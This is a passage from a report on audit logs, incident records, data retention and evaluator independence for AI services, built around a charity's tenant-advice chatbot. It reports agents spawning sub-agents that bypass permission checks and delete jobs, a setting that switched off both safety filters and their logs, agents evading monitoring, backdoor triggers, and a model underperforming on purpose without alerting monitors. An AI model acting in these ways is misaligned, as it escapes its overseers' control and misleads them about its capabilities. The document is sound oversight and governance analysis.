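Staff can also use the version number to find other tenants with the same problem. Between 26 May and 6 July, 101 conversations gave a date based on the old page, and 34 of those tenants had left a phone number. The director had accepted about 40 wrong dates a month from all causes, and this fault alone went well past that. The director had also required every date to link to its source, but this did not prevent the harm. The link opened the corrected page, which showed a different period from the one in the answer, but many tenants would not have followed it.

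### Extra records for agents

An agent is a model that can take actions in other systems as well as write answers. If the charity let its chatbot book appointments and send letters to landlords, the log would also have to show:

- the account the agent used and its permissions at that moment
- the exact request it sent and the other system's reply
- who approved the action, if anyone did
- any further agents it started, and the permissions it passed on to them.

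The agent's permissions need to be recorded at the time because someone may tighten them after an incident. An investigator who saw only the current settings might then conclude that the agent could not have sent the letter.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident for which no such log existed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*,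 quotes the company's admission that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees".

The agent's own account of what it did can't replace a log, because the model may write a plausible explanation that is wrong. The other system's record is a better check. If the chatbot's log shows that it emailed a letter to a landlord at 10:15, the charity's email system should show that email too.

### Recording changes

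A change record states what changed, why, who approved it and which tests staff reran. It should cover guidance pages, instructions, filters, settings and the search index as well as the model. The charity's entry after the complaint might read:

"In change 143, on 7 July 2026, we rebuilt the search index, which still held the old version of page 87. Saving a page now rebuilds the index automatically. We reran all 100 deadline questions and got 1 late date and 1 early one, compared with 6 late and 1 early on the old index. The head of advice approved the change. Restoring the index saved on 6 July would undo it."

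The entry for 26 May should have prompted someone to ask about tests, since changing a legal period is more than a text edit. Rerunning the few questions that draw on page 87 would have taken minutes. A new model version requires rerunning the whole set, in both Polish and English, because it could affect any answer. In an emergency, the charity may have to make the change first and test it the same day, and it should record that it did so.

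The test questions need change records too. When the period fell from 28 days to 14, the correct answers to some questions changed. If nobody had updated the answer key, a chatbot using the old page would have passed and a corrected one would have failed.

The charity should also file any notice the developer sends about a model update, with the date it arrived. If the answers to the nightly questions suggest an unannounced update, the charity should record it as a suspicion and add the developer's reply when it comes.

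### Recording incidents

The incident record for the eviction case should begin on 6 July, when the complaint arrives, rather than when staff work out the cause. Each addition needs its own date and author, and nobody should overwrite earlier ones. If an adviser first suspects the model and staff later find the fault in the index, the original suspicion stays in the record. A court may need to know what the charity believed on a given day and whether it acted sensibly on that belief.

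The incident record should link to the log entries and the relevant changes, and state who was harmed, whom the charity has told and who will check that the repair worked. The charity should also record near misses, because an adviser who notices a wrong date before the tenant relies on it has found the same fault with much less harm done.

The charity should also record how it counted the 101 conversations, because a count depends on where people looked. A dispute about Anthropic's test runs shows why outsiders care how a count was made. In a letter of 10 August 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had "yet to release the relevant logs" for three incidents in which its models hacked other companies. In a follow-up letter, the office said Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006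 runs had covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents.

The charity could publish a short list of known faults and the dates they affected, without any tenant's details, so that tenants are not left as uninformed as the subpostmasters were. A tenant who had asked about a notice in June could then find out that the answer might have been wrong.

### When the service closes

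Complaints can arrive after a service has closed, so the charity should keep the final technical file, the change and incident records, and every version of the instructions, pages and index that a surviving log entry refers to. It also needs a named person who can still open these files, because they are little use if the only person with the password has left.

The charity cannot keep the model, which runs on the developer's computers. Before the developer retires that version, the charity can run its full set of test questions one last time and save the answers. The saved answers are a poor replacement for the model, because nobody can use them to see how it would answer a new question, but they would show how that version handled deadlines.

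If the charity closes, another organisation has to take over the records. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires member states to arrange for the documentation of high-risk systems to remain available when a provider goes bankrupt or stops trading. The article does not mention logs, so the charity would have to arrange for those itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main rules on operational records apply only to high-risk systems, so they would cover a chatbot that ranked housing applicants for a council, but not the present chatbot. The charity would be the provider of the ranking system, and the council would be its "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

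| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months; monitor the system; report serious incidents to the provider and then the authorities |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

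Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which fields to log.

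The six-month periods are minimums, and the right period depends on the system's purpose. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change these periods. Each organisation is responsible only for the logs under its control, so the charity and the council would need to agree in their contract which of them keeps which fields. Otherwise the council might hold the applicant's final ranking and the charity might hold the model's input, with no shared reference number to link the two.

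Under the Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The reporting deadline shortens to ten days for a death, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

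If the ranking system placed disabled applicants lower because of their disability, the charity would probably have to report it. A wrong eviction date fits the definition less clearly, even if a tenant loses her home, because bad advice does not by itself breach a fundamental-rights obligation. Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. Saving the faulty index before rebuilding it is good practice because it preserves evidence of the cause.

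Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. The most important law for this chatbot is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any log that could identify a tenant.

### How long to keep conversations

The chatbot's 40,000 monthly conversations have six exchanges each, which makes 240,000 log entries a month. At 4 kilobytes per entry, they take up 960 megabytes. Six years of entries would take up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, so storage is no reason to delete any of them.

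Privacy is a reason to limit how long logs are kept. In a conversation about rent, a tenant may mention debts, an illness or a violent partner. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and the possibility of a future complaint is too broad a purpose because it would justify keeping almost anything forever. But deleting everything after 30 days would have destroyed the eviction record on 3 July, three days before the tenant complained.

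Courts can also override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. OpenAI normally erased ChatGPT conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. The publishers worried that this would destroy evidence of users obtaining their articles through the chatbot. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

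The order covered conversations that users had deleted and those that the law or OpenAI's own policy would otherwise have required it to delete. It applied to the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT, and to businesses whose own software used OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed to retain nothing. If the charity had been one of these businesses and had no such agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep its tenants' conversations because of a dispute about newspaper articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

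OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for relevant ones instead. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

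The publishers needed the outputs to prove what ChatGPT had produced, but the first order affected a great many people who had never asked about a newspaper article. Well-organised logs make it easier to propose a narrower order. In the eviction case, the charity could offer to preserve the 101 conversations that used the old page, along with a random sample for comparison, and let the rest expire on schedule. It should also tell tenants that a court may require it to keep a conversation longer than usual.

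The developer's own copy may not last long enough to help. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, then deletes them automatically. It keeps them partly for security. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several attacks using stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time. But business customers with sensitive data objected to the rule, and in September *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing away from it for them. A provider that chooses not to have the developer keep this data gives its users more privacy and becomes the only organisation that can reconstruct a bad answer.

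A reasonable schedule for the charity would separate what tenants wrote from the technical details.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of conversations | Six months | Leaves time for most complaints; matches the minimum for high-risk systems |
| Entries without the text | Six years | The usual limit for a negligence claim in England |
| Conversations linked to a complaint | Until the complaint and any court case end | Evidence for both sides |
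| Versions of pages, instructions and the index | As long as any entry refers to them | Entries are hard to interpret without them |

A tenant who complained after a year would have to supply the wording of the answer herself, perhaps from a screenshot. The shortened entry would still show that the search had returned version 3 of page 87. This schedule will disadvantage some tenants, particularly those who kept no copy and discovered the mistake late. The charity could reduce their number by letting every tenant download the conversation when it ends.

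### Controlling access and detecting alterations

Most staff never need to read a conversation. An engineer checking why the chatbot is slow needs times and settings, while an adviser handling a complaint needs one tenant's text. The charity could let staff see only the fields their role requires, and require a second person's approval for a search across many conversations. It should also log who opened which records, so that it can check whether an employee has looked up a neighbour.

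Outside researchers can sometimes do their work without seeing individual conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied summaries of grouped conversations. Anthropic left out small groups of conversations to protect privacy. Researchers could learn from such summaries that many tenants ask about eviction, but not why a service gave one tenant a wrong date.

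Redaction means removing identifying details from the text. Software can find most phone numbers and email addresses, but a rule that also removed dates would delete the date of the tenant's notice, and nobody could then work out her deadline. Redacted text can still identify someone. "I'm the only wheelchair user in the block" contains no name, but the landlord would know who wrote it. The charity should therefore protect redacted conversations almost as carefully as the originals and delete them on the same schedule.

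Deletion has to cover backups and copies staff have exported to spreadsheets. A common approach is to let backups expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, and to reapply deletions if the charity has to restore one. The charity should keep a record of each deletion run, giving the date and the number of entries but not their content. If a court later asks why a conversation is missing, the charity can then show that it followed its normal schedule and did not remove the entry because of the complaint.

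Access controls do not stop an authorised person from altering a record. Tamper-evident hashing would make it easier to detect temporary changes like those a respondent described to Chappidi and colleagues. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing "29 June" to "15 June" in an entry would produce a completely different string.

The log can chain these fingerprints together. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint stored with it is

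*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so altering entry 500 changes the fingerprint of every later entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all. To guard against this, the charity can send the latest fingerprint every evening to an outside party, such as its auditor. The auditor learns nothing about the tenants but can later check that the log still produces the same fingerprint. With the widely used SHA-256 function, each fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a month's fingerprints take up less than 8 megabytes.

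Deleting a conversation after six months would break a simple chain, because nobody could recalculate the conversation's fingerprint. The charity can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chained entry, so the chain can still be checked after the text is deleted. But someone could guess a short message, such as "yes" or a phone number, hash it and look for a matching fingerprint. The charity should therefore add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

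Hashing shows whether anyone has altered an entry since the charity last sent a fingerprint to its auditor, but it doesn't show whether the entry was accurate when written or detect when the software stops writing entries.

### A setting that turned off both the filter and its log

Anthropic's August report disclosed a logging failure that lasted eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the report's explanation that a flag intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. That traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Roughly 50,000 people vetted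 by outside vendors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time.

Anthropic had kept the conversations themselves, so it could search them. It used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

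This is reassuring up to a point, but Anthropic was checking its own failure with its own model, which could have missed something. The Next Web notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic had not used its power to demand an outside review. The search was possible only because the transcripts still existed. If Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days, it would have had almost nothing from the first ten months.

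The failure also made an earlier safety report wrong. Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms in its first Risk Report, which it published in February 2026 while the filters were off. It has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere without its knowledge.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the website yage.ai, recommends separate controls for blocking and logging, so that staff who turn off a filter for a test still get a record of what it would have caught. It also suggests regularly sending the filter messages it should block and treating any that get through as a sign that the filter has failed. The charity could have a program send the chatbot the message "I have a court hearing tomorrow" every night, and alert an adviser if the log does not show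 a handover.

A day without handovers to advisers can be a sign that the filter has stopped working. If the filter normally passes on ten conversations a day, and these arrive independently, a day with none should occur by chance about once in 22,000 days. An alarm for such days would catch a failure quickly, although the charity would have to adjust it for weekends and holidays.

The charity can also compare its log with the developer's monthly invoice, which the charity does not control. The developer charges for each request to the model, so the invoice shows roughly how many exchanges took place. If the invoice lists 252,000 requests, the log holds 240,000 entries and the nightly tests account for 700, the remaining 11,300 requests need explaining. Some may be automatic retries, but others could be conversations missing from the log.

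## Choosing an evaluator and protecting its independence

The charity is still checking itself when it compares its log with the developer's invoice. If it wants tenants, funders or a court to believe its error rate, someone else has to measure it. Any evaluator it approaches will probably claim to be independent. Readers can test that claim if they know who selected the evaluator, who paid, who set the scope and method, who controlled publication, and what other ties the evaluator had to the charity.

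| Part of independence | Threat | Safeguard | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The organisation shops for a lenient evaluator | A funder, regulator or pool chooses | Who drew up the shortlist, and whether an earlier evaluator quit or lost the work |
| Payment | The evaluator softens its findings to win the next contract | A fixed fee, and no client that supplies much of the evaluator's income | The share of income that comes from the client and its staff |
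| Scope and method | The organisation steers the tests away from weak spots | The evaluator writes the tests and can widen the scope | A list of exclusions, with who asked for each |
| Publication | The organisation delays, cuts or buries the report | A right to publish, with narrow grounds for redaction | The contract clause, and the dates of the draft and final versions |
| Other ties | Shares, job offers, family or a rival's money influence the result | Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods | Signed declarations that cover recent years and pending offers |

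### Selection, payment and control of the report

A White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but readers can easily check the criticism against the accord's text.

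At a minimum, an evaluator's fee should not depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an evaluator may still fear losing future work or access after a bad report, and recommends that no single client supply a material share of an audit firm's revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. That would be hard to meet in AI because there are few large developers to work for. The paper roughly estimates that its lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so an evaluator with an income of $4 million could reach 15% with one such audit.

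Who sets the scope of an evaluation can matter as much as who pays for it. If the charity asked an evaluator to test only questions in English, a good score would not show whether Polish speakers get good answers. Desai also warns about firms that review controls they helped to design, as an evaluator would if it had written the charity's filter.

The organisation needs some influence over the report, because evaluators make mistakes and may include private information. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of research organisations that assess AI, sets limits on that influence. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside the largest developers, but most of its terms would suit a small contract too. Under these terms, evaluators should keep full editorial control. The company may redact material only for a limited time,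 and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board, and have funding that would continue after an unfavourable finding.

### Donations, shares and job offers

Evaluators that refuse fees from developers may still depend on donations from the developers' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses such funding in unusual detail. In 2025, the non-profit received 6% of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing from the companies, and had carried out no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026. Unrestricted donations give the donors no formal control over Transluce's work, but it would lose a large share of its revenue if they stopped giving. Because Transluce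 publishes the figures, readers can decide how much to discount its findings on Anthropic.

Transluce bars its staff from evaluating a developer if they work for that developer, or if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it. It wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, so it helped to set that standard.

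In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, the forum's most detailed critic, describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among all three. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, tests for conflicts of interest by considering whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks many readers would, and compares the arrangement to oil companies funding environmental inspectors through a charity. The funding links do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they do affect whether a sceptical reader should accept one without seeing the evidence.

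Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) describes gaps in AEF-1. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". This leaves out someone who resigned last month or has a pending job offer. Citing METR's disclosures, Bak-Coleman says one evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the correct answer to the question was still "No". The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

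Another gap is money from a competitor. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines handle this situation with a rule that lets a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

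### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over late disclosure concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, released in November 2024. Epoch had commissioned the problems from mathematicians and mostly kept them private. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch's paper on the benchmark first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a version released that same day.

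In January 2025 a user of the online forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had also scored o3 itself, though readers had taken the score as the result of an independent test.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

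Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using more computing power, a better harness (the software around the model) or a different selection of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers, but outsiders could not rule that out when they first read the score, so the late disclosure of OpenAI's funding still damaged trust in the result. An evaluator can avoid this by refusing any contract that stops it from naming its funder, and by telling all contributors who the funder is before they start work.

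### Comparing the available evaluators

| Evaluator | Expertise | Access | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Knows the service and its history | Usually the fullest | The employer controls pay and promotion |
| Commercial firm | Strong on controls and evidence, often weaker on model behaviour | Set by contract | Wants repeat business, and may also sell advice |
| Non-profit evaluator | Often strong on model behaviour and severe risks | By agreement, which the developer can end | Donors and former colleagues at developers |
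| Government institute | Can draw on classified knowledge, for example about weapons | By agreement or legal power | Political pressure, including to help national companies |
| Academic | Research methods and specialist subjects | Often only the public version | Grants, free computing credits and future jobs |
| Uninvited researcher | Varies; may know the affected users best | Whatever an ordinary user can see | Few ties to the company, but may gain from a dramatic finding |

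An internal team can test a service every day and find faults while they are easy to fix. The charity's head of advice knows which deadline rules changed last spring and which guidance page tenants misread, and an outsider would need days to learn this. An internal tester who reports to the trustees is freer to criticise than one who reports to the person who launched the chatbot. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that some internal audit teams are somewhat independent of product teams, but considers this too little to reassure outsiders on its own.

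Developers tend to see a smaller role for outsiders. In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers, described outside assessment as useful "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal work. It said outsiders could confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, and supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. It considered outside assessment most valuable when a model is close to a dangerous level of capability or when its safeguards are new. For models well below that level, it said a limited check of the developer's work might be enough. It also said sufficiently independent people inside the company could do some of the open-ended testing.

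Reserving outside evaluation for models near the danger level is a reasonable way to ration scarce experts. Someone who knows how to culture viruses is more useful testing a model that might help make a weapon than repeating routine tests on a weak one. But the developer decides how close its model is to that level, and therefore whether outside evaluation is needed, so an outsider who disagrees might never get the chance to object.

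The third purpose, extra expertise, requires little independence because the developer is only trying to learn, but independence matters a great deal if the developer wants to cite the result publicly. CDT (2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, similarly advises matching an assessment's independence to its goal. It also recommends that assessors disclose their methods, assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

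Few evaluators have all the skills an audit needs. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that AI companies often hire away those who do. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Kahn that audits could use mixed teams, perhaps drawn from an accounting firm, a security firm, a safety non-profit and a university. Brundage's institute, AVERI, campaigns for audits but does not sell them. It has accepted donations from current and former employees of AI developers and from an AI insurance company.

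An evaluator's independence also depends on whether it could survive losing its access to developers. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's existence. An evaluator whose only product depends on privileged access to two companies would find it harder to publish an unfavourable report about either. Uninvited researchers have no such access to lose, but a company might sue them or close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes legal protection for good-faith research, provided that researchers follow established practice.

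### Proposed remedies

The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that current proposals range from audits of particular uses to a single national testing body. Most of the remedies below address only one or two of the five parts of independence.

Disclosing an evaluator's ties is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, and readers need that information even if other safeguards are in place. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. Funders and regulators can use a list of an evaluator's donors to choose a different evaluator, while a tenant can't do much with it.

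Cooling-off periods stop people from moving directly between a developer and its auditor. A long period would exclude many of the few people who understand the systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that people who recently left the developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such tie. The lead auditor should hold no shares in the developer and sign the findings, a practice that has improved financial audits.

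Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to reject one evaluator and hire another that accepts less access or a gag clause. They would help most with scope and publication. If every evaluator insists on the same right to publish, a developer can't avoid it by switching evaluators. But evaluators have to refuse weaker terms, and a new firm short of customers will be tempted to accept them.

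Pooled funding would prevent developers from choosing their own assessors or paying them directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate so that none spent too long with one company. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 of the lightest audits.

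The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. This comes closest to the Gujarat reforms, in which researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a pool. But the fee would be optional, so a developer that disliked its auditor might leave the scheme. A law could prevent that by requiring the largest companies to take part.

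Accreditation checks whether an evaluator is competent and follows rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and interface, a European think tank, wants the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme. The AI Office has started with a more modest proposal, a system for scoring evaluators of the most capable models. It presented the system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need relevant expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Some of the experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, which suggests these are the hardest parts to score.

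Accreditation alone would not have protected Enron's investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had plenty of qualified accountants, but it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards, inspects audits and can punish auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an overseer modeled on this board, with standards approved by the government. It also suggests a public tracker showing each developer's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. An overseer could catch careless work and undisclosed ties, but auditors would still have an incentive to please the companies that choose and pay them. Pooled funding could remove that incentive.

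### Organising an engagement

Even a well-chosen evaluator needs a way to divide up the work and decide whom to question. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers four free documents for this. A responsibility matrix shows who should do what at each stage of the lifecycle. An interview protocol lists questions for each group, including leaders, developers, users and people the system affects. A "maturity matrix" describes good practice at each stage, so the evaluator can grade both how people worked and what they produced. The fourth document is a template for a report with recommendations.

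Kim and colleagues call the process "assurance" rather than "audit" because it examines how people build and run a system as well as its results, and because they want organisations to use it early and voluntarily. The table adapts the approach to the charity, using invented entries.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Interview question | Where to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Director | Which questions must the chatbot never answer? | Purpose entry in the technical file |
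| Data | Head of advice | What happens after you correct a guidance page? | Change record and date of the search index |
| Testing | Head of advice and engineer | Who chose the 100 deadline questions? | Change record for the test questions |
| Operation | Advisers | What do you do when a tenant quotes a wrong date? | Incident records |
| Use | No duty; tenants are the people affected | Did you open the link under the date? | The director's reasons for accepting the risk |

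The question about guidance pages could have exposed the fault behind the wrong eviction date. The head of advice might have answered that saving a page updates the chatbot, while the engineer believed that advisers asked for a new index when they needed one. Each answer sounds fine alone, but an evaluator who heard both would know, without questioning the chatbot, that nobody was rebuilding the index.

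Kim and colleagues tried their process on a large private company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report that the process worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. They also learned that evaluators need freedom to adapt the steps, and that the timing of an assessment matters. Faults are usually cheaper to fix when found early.

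This evidence is encouraging but early. The researchers applied their own method, and the experts judged whether it looked useful but did not run an assessment themselves. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies, and do not claim to show that better processes cause better results. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An employee from another department could meet that definition, so a report labelled "third-party assurance" may not come from an independent evaluator.

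### What the charity can afford

Suppose the charity has £5,000. That would not pay for an audit like those proposed for large developers, but the charity does not need one, because it mainly wants to know how often tenants get a wrong deadline and whether staff would notice. It has four realistic offers.

| Offer | Price | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial firm reviews the technical file | £5,000 | Experience with records and controls | No money left to test answers |
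| A university law clinic tests the chatbot | Free | Legal knowledge and freedom to publish | Students are available only in term time |
| Another housing charity swaps reviews | Free | Knows the work | Each side has a reason to go easy on the other |
| A retired housing solicitor and a freelance engineer | £5,000 | Covers both answers and records | Depends on two people's judgement |

The last offer is probably the best. At £500 a day, the solicitor could work for six days. Checking 200 logged answers about deadlines, at five minutes each, would take about 17 hours, which leaves time for interviews and a short report. The engineer could spend two days, at £1,000 each, checking the search index, the filter and the logs. The law clinic would be a good second choice if the charity can wait until term starts, and the clinic could repeat part of the work the following year.

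The charity should ask its main funder to choose the two evaluators and pay them directly. A page of terms would cover the rest. The evaluators pick the sample and receive the full fee whatever they find. The charity has ten working days to correct factual errors in the report, and may remove only tenants' details and the filter's trigger words. The report goes to the trustees and the funder on the same day, and the evaluators may publish it. Both evaluators declare any work they have done in the past four years for the charity, the developer or a local landlord, and any job they are discussing with one of these parties.

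Before the evaluators arrive, the head of advice should check a different sample of answers and fix any mistakes, so that the charity does not pay a solicitor to find problems its own staff could have caught. The funder is also not neutral, because it paid for the chatbot and may have told its own donors that the project was a success. The report should therefore state that the funder selected the evaluators and how much it had already spent on the service.

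## Deciding what the evaluator may see

The solicitor and the engineer can report only on what the charity lets them examine. Evaluators should therefore settle what they may see before they agree to answer a question, and readers should check that the access was deep enough to support the conclusion.

### What each kind of access can show

The table gives invented examples of claims that an evaluator could and could not support with each kind of access alone.

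| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | "The chatbot gave a wrong deadline in 6 of 200 test questions." | "The model cannot help anyone build a weapon." |
| Interface with safeguards reduced | "With its filters off, the model completed 12 of 50 dangerous tasks." | "The model has no hidden dangerous abilities." |
| Reasoning traces | "In 30 failed tests the model had worked out the answer and then refused to give it." | "The model never deceives, because its reasoning never mentions deception." |
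| Model internals | "After brief retraining, the model could do a task it had failed before." | "Staff use the model only as company policy allows." |
| Documents and staff | "The head of safety saw the test results before approving the release." | "The monitoring described in the documents works." |
| Live internal systems | "On 12 March an agent could avoid monitoring by changing one setting." | "No agent can avoid monitoring today." |

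An evaluator who wants to know how often tenants receive a wrong date should test the public product. That product is a poor guide to what a model could do without its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that filters can hide a model's abilities, and that limits on the number of questions can leave an evaluator with too few answers for a reliable estimate.

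A developer can avoid both problems by providing a special interface. The interface might offer a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and a switch for the filters. By testing with the filters on and off, an evaluator can estimate how much protection they give. But she still sees only the answers to questions she thought of asking. Thousands of questions could fail to reveal a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears.

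Reasoning traces are the working that many models write out before they answer. When a model fails a test, the trace can help show whether it lacked the ability or held back. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator raw traces from their most capable internal models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) cites a METR finding that monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour on average when they could read a model's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. Traces may be getting less dependable, though. OpenAI's Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. When prompted to underperform in tests, it could do so without alerting monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance.

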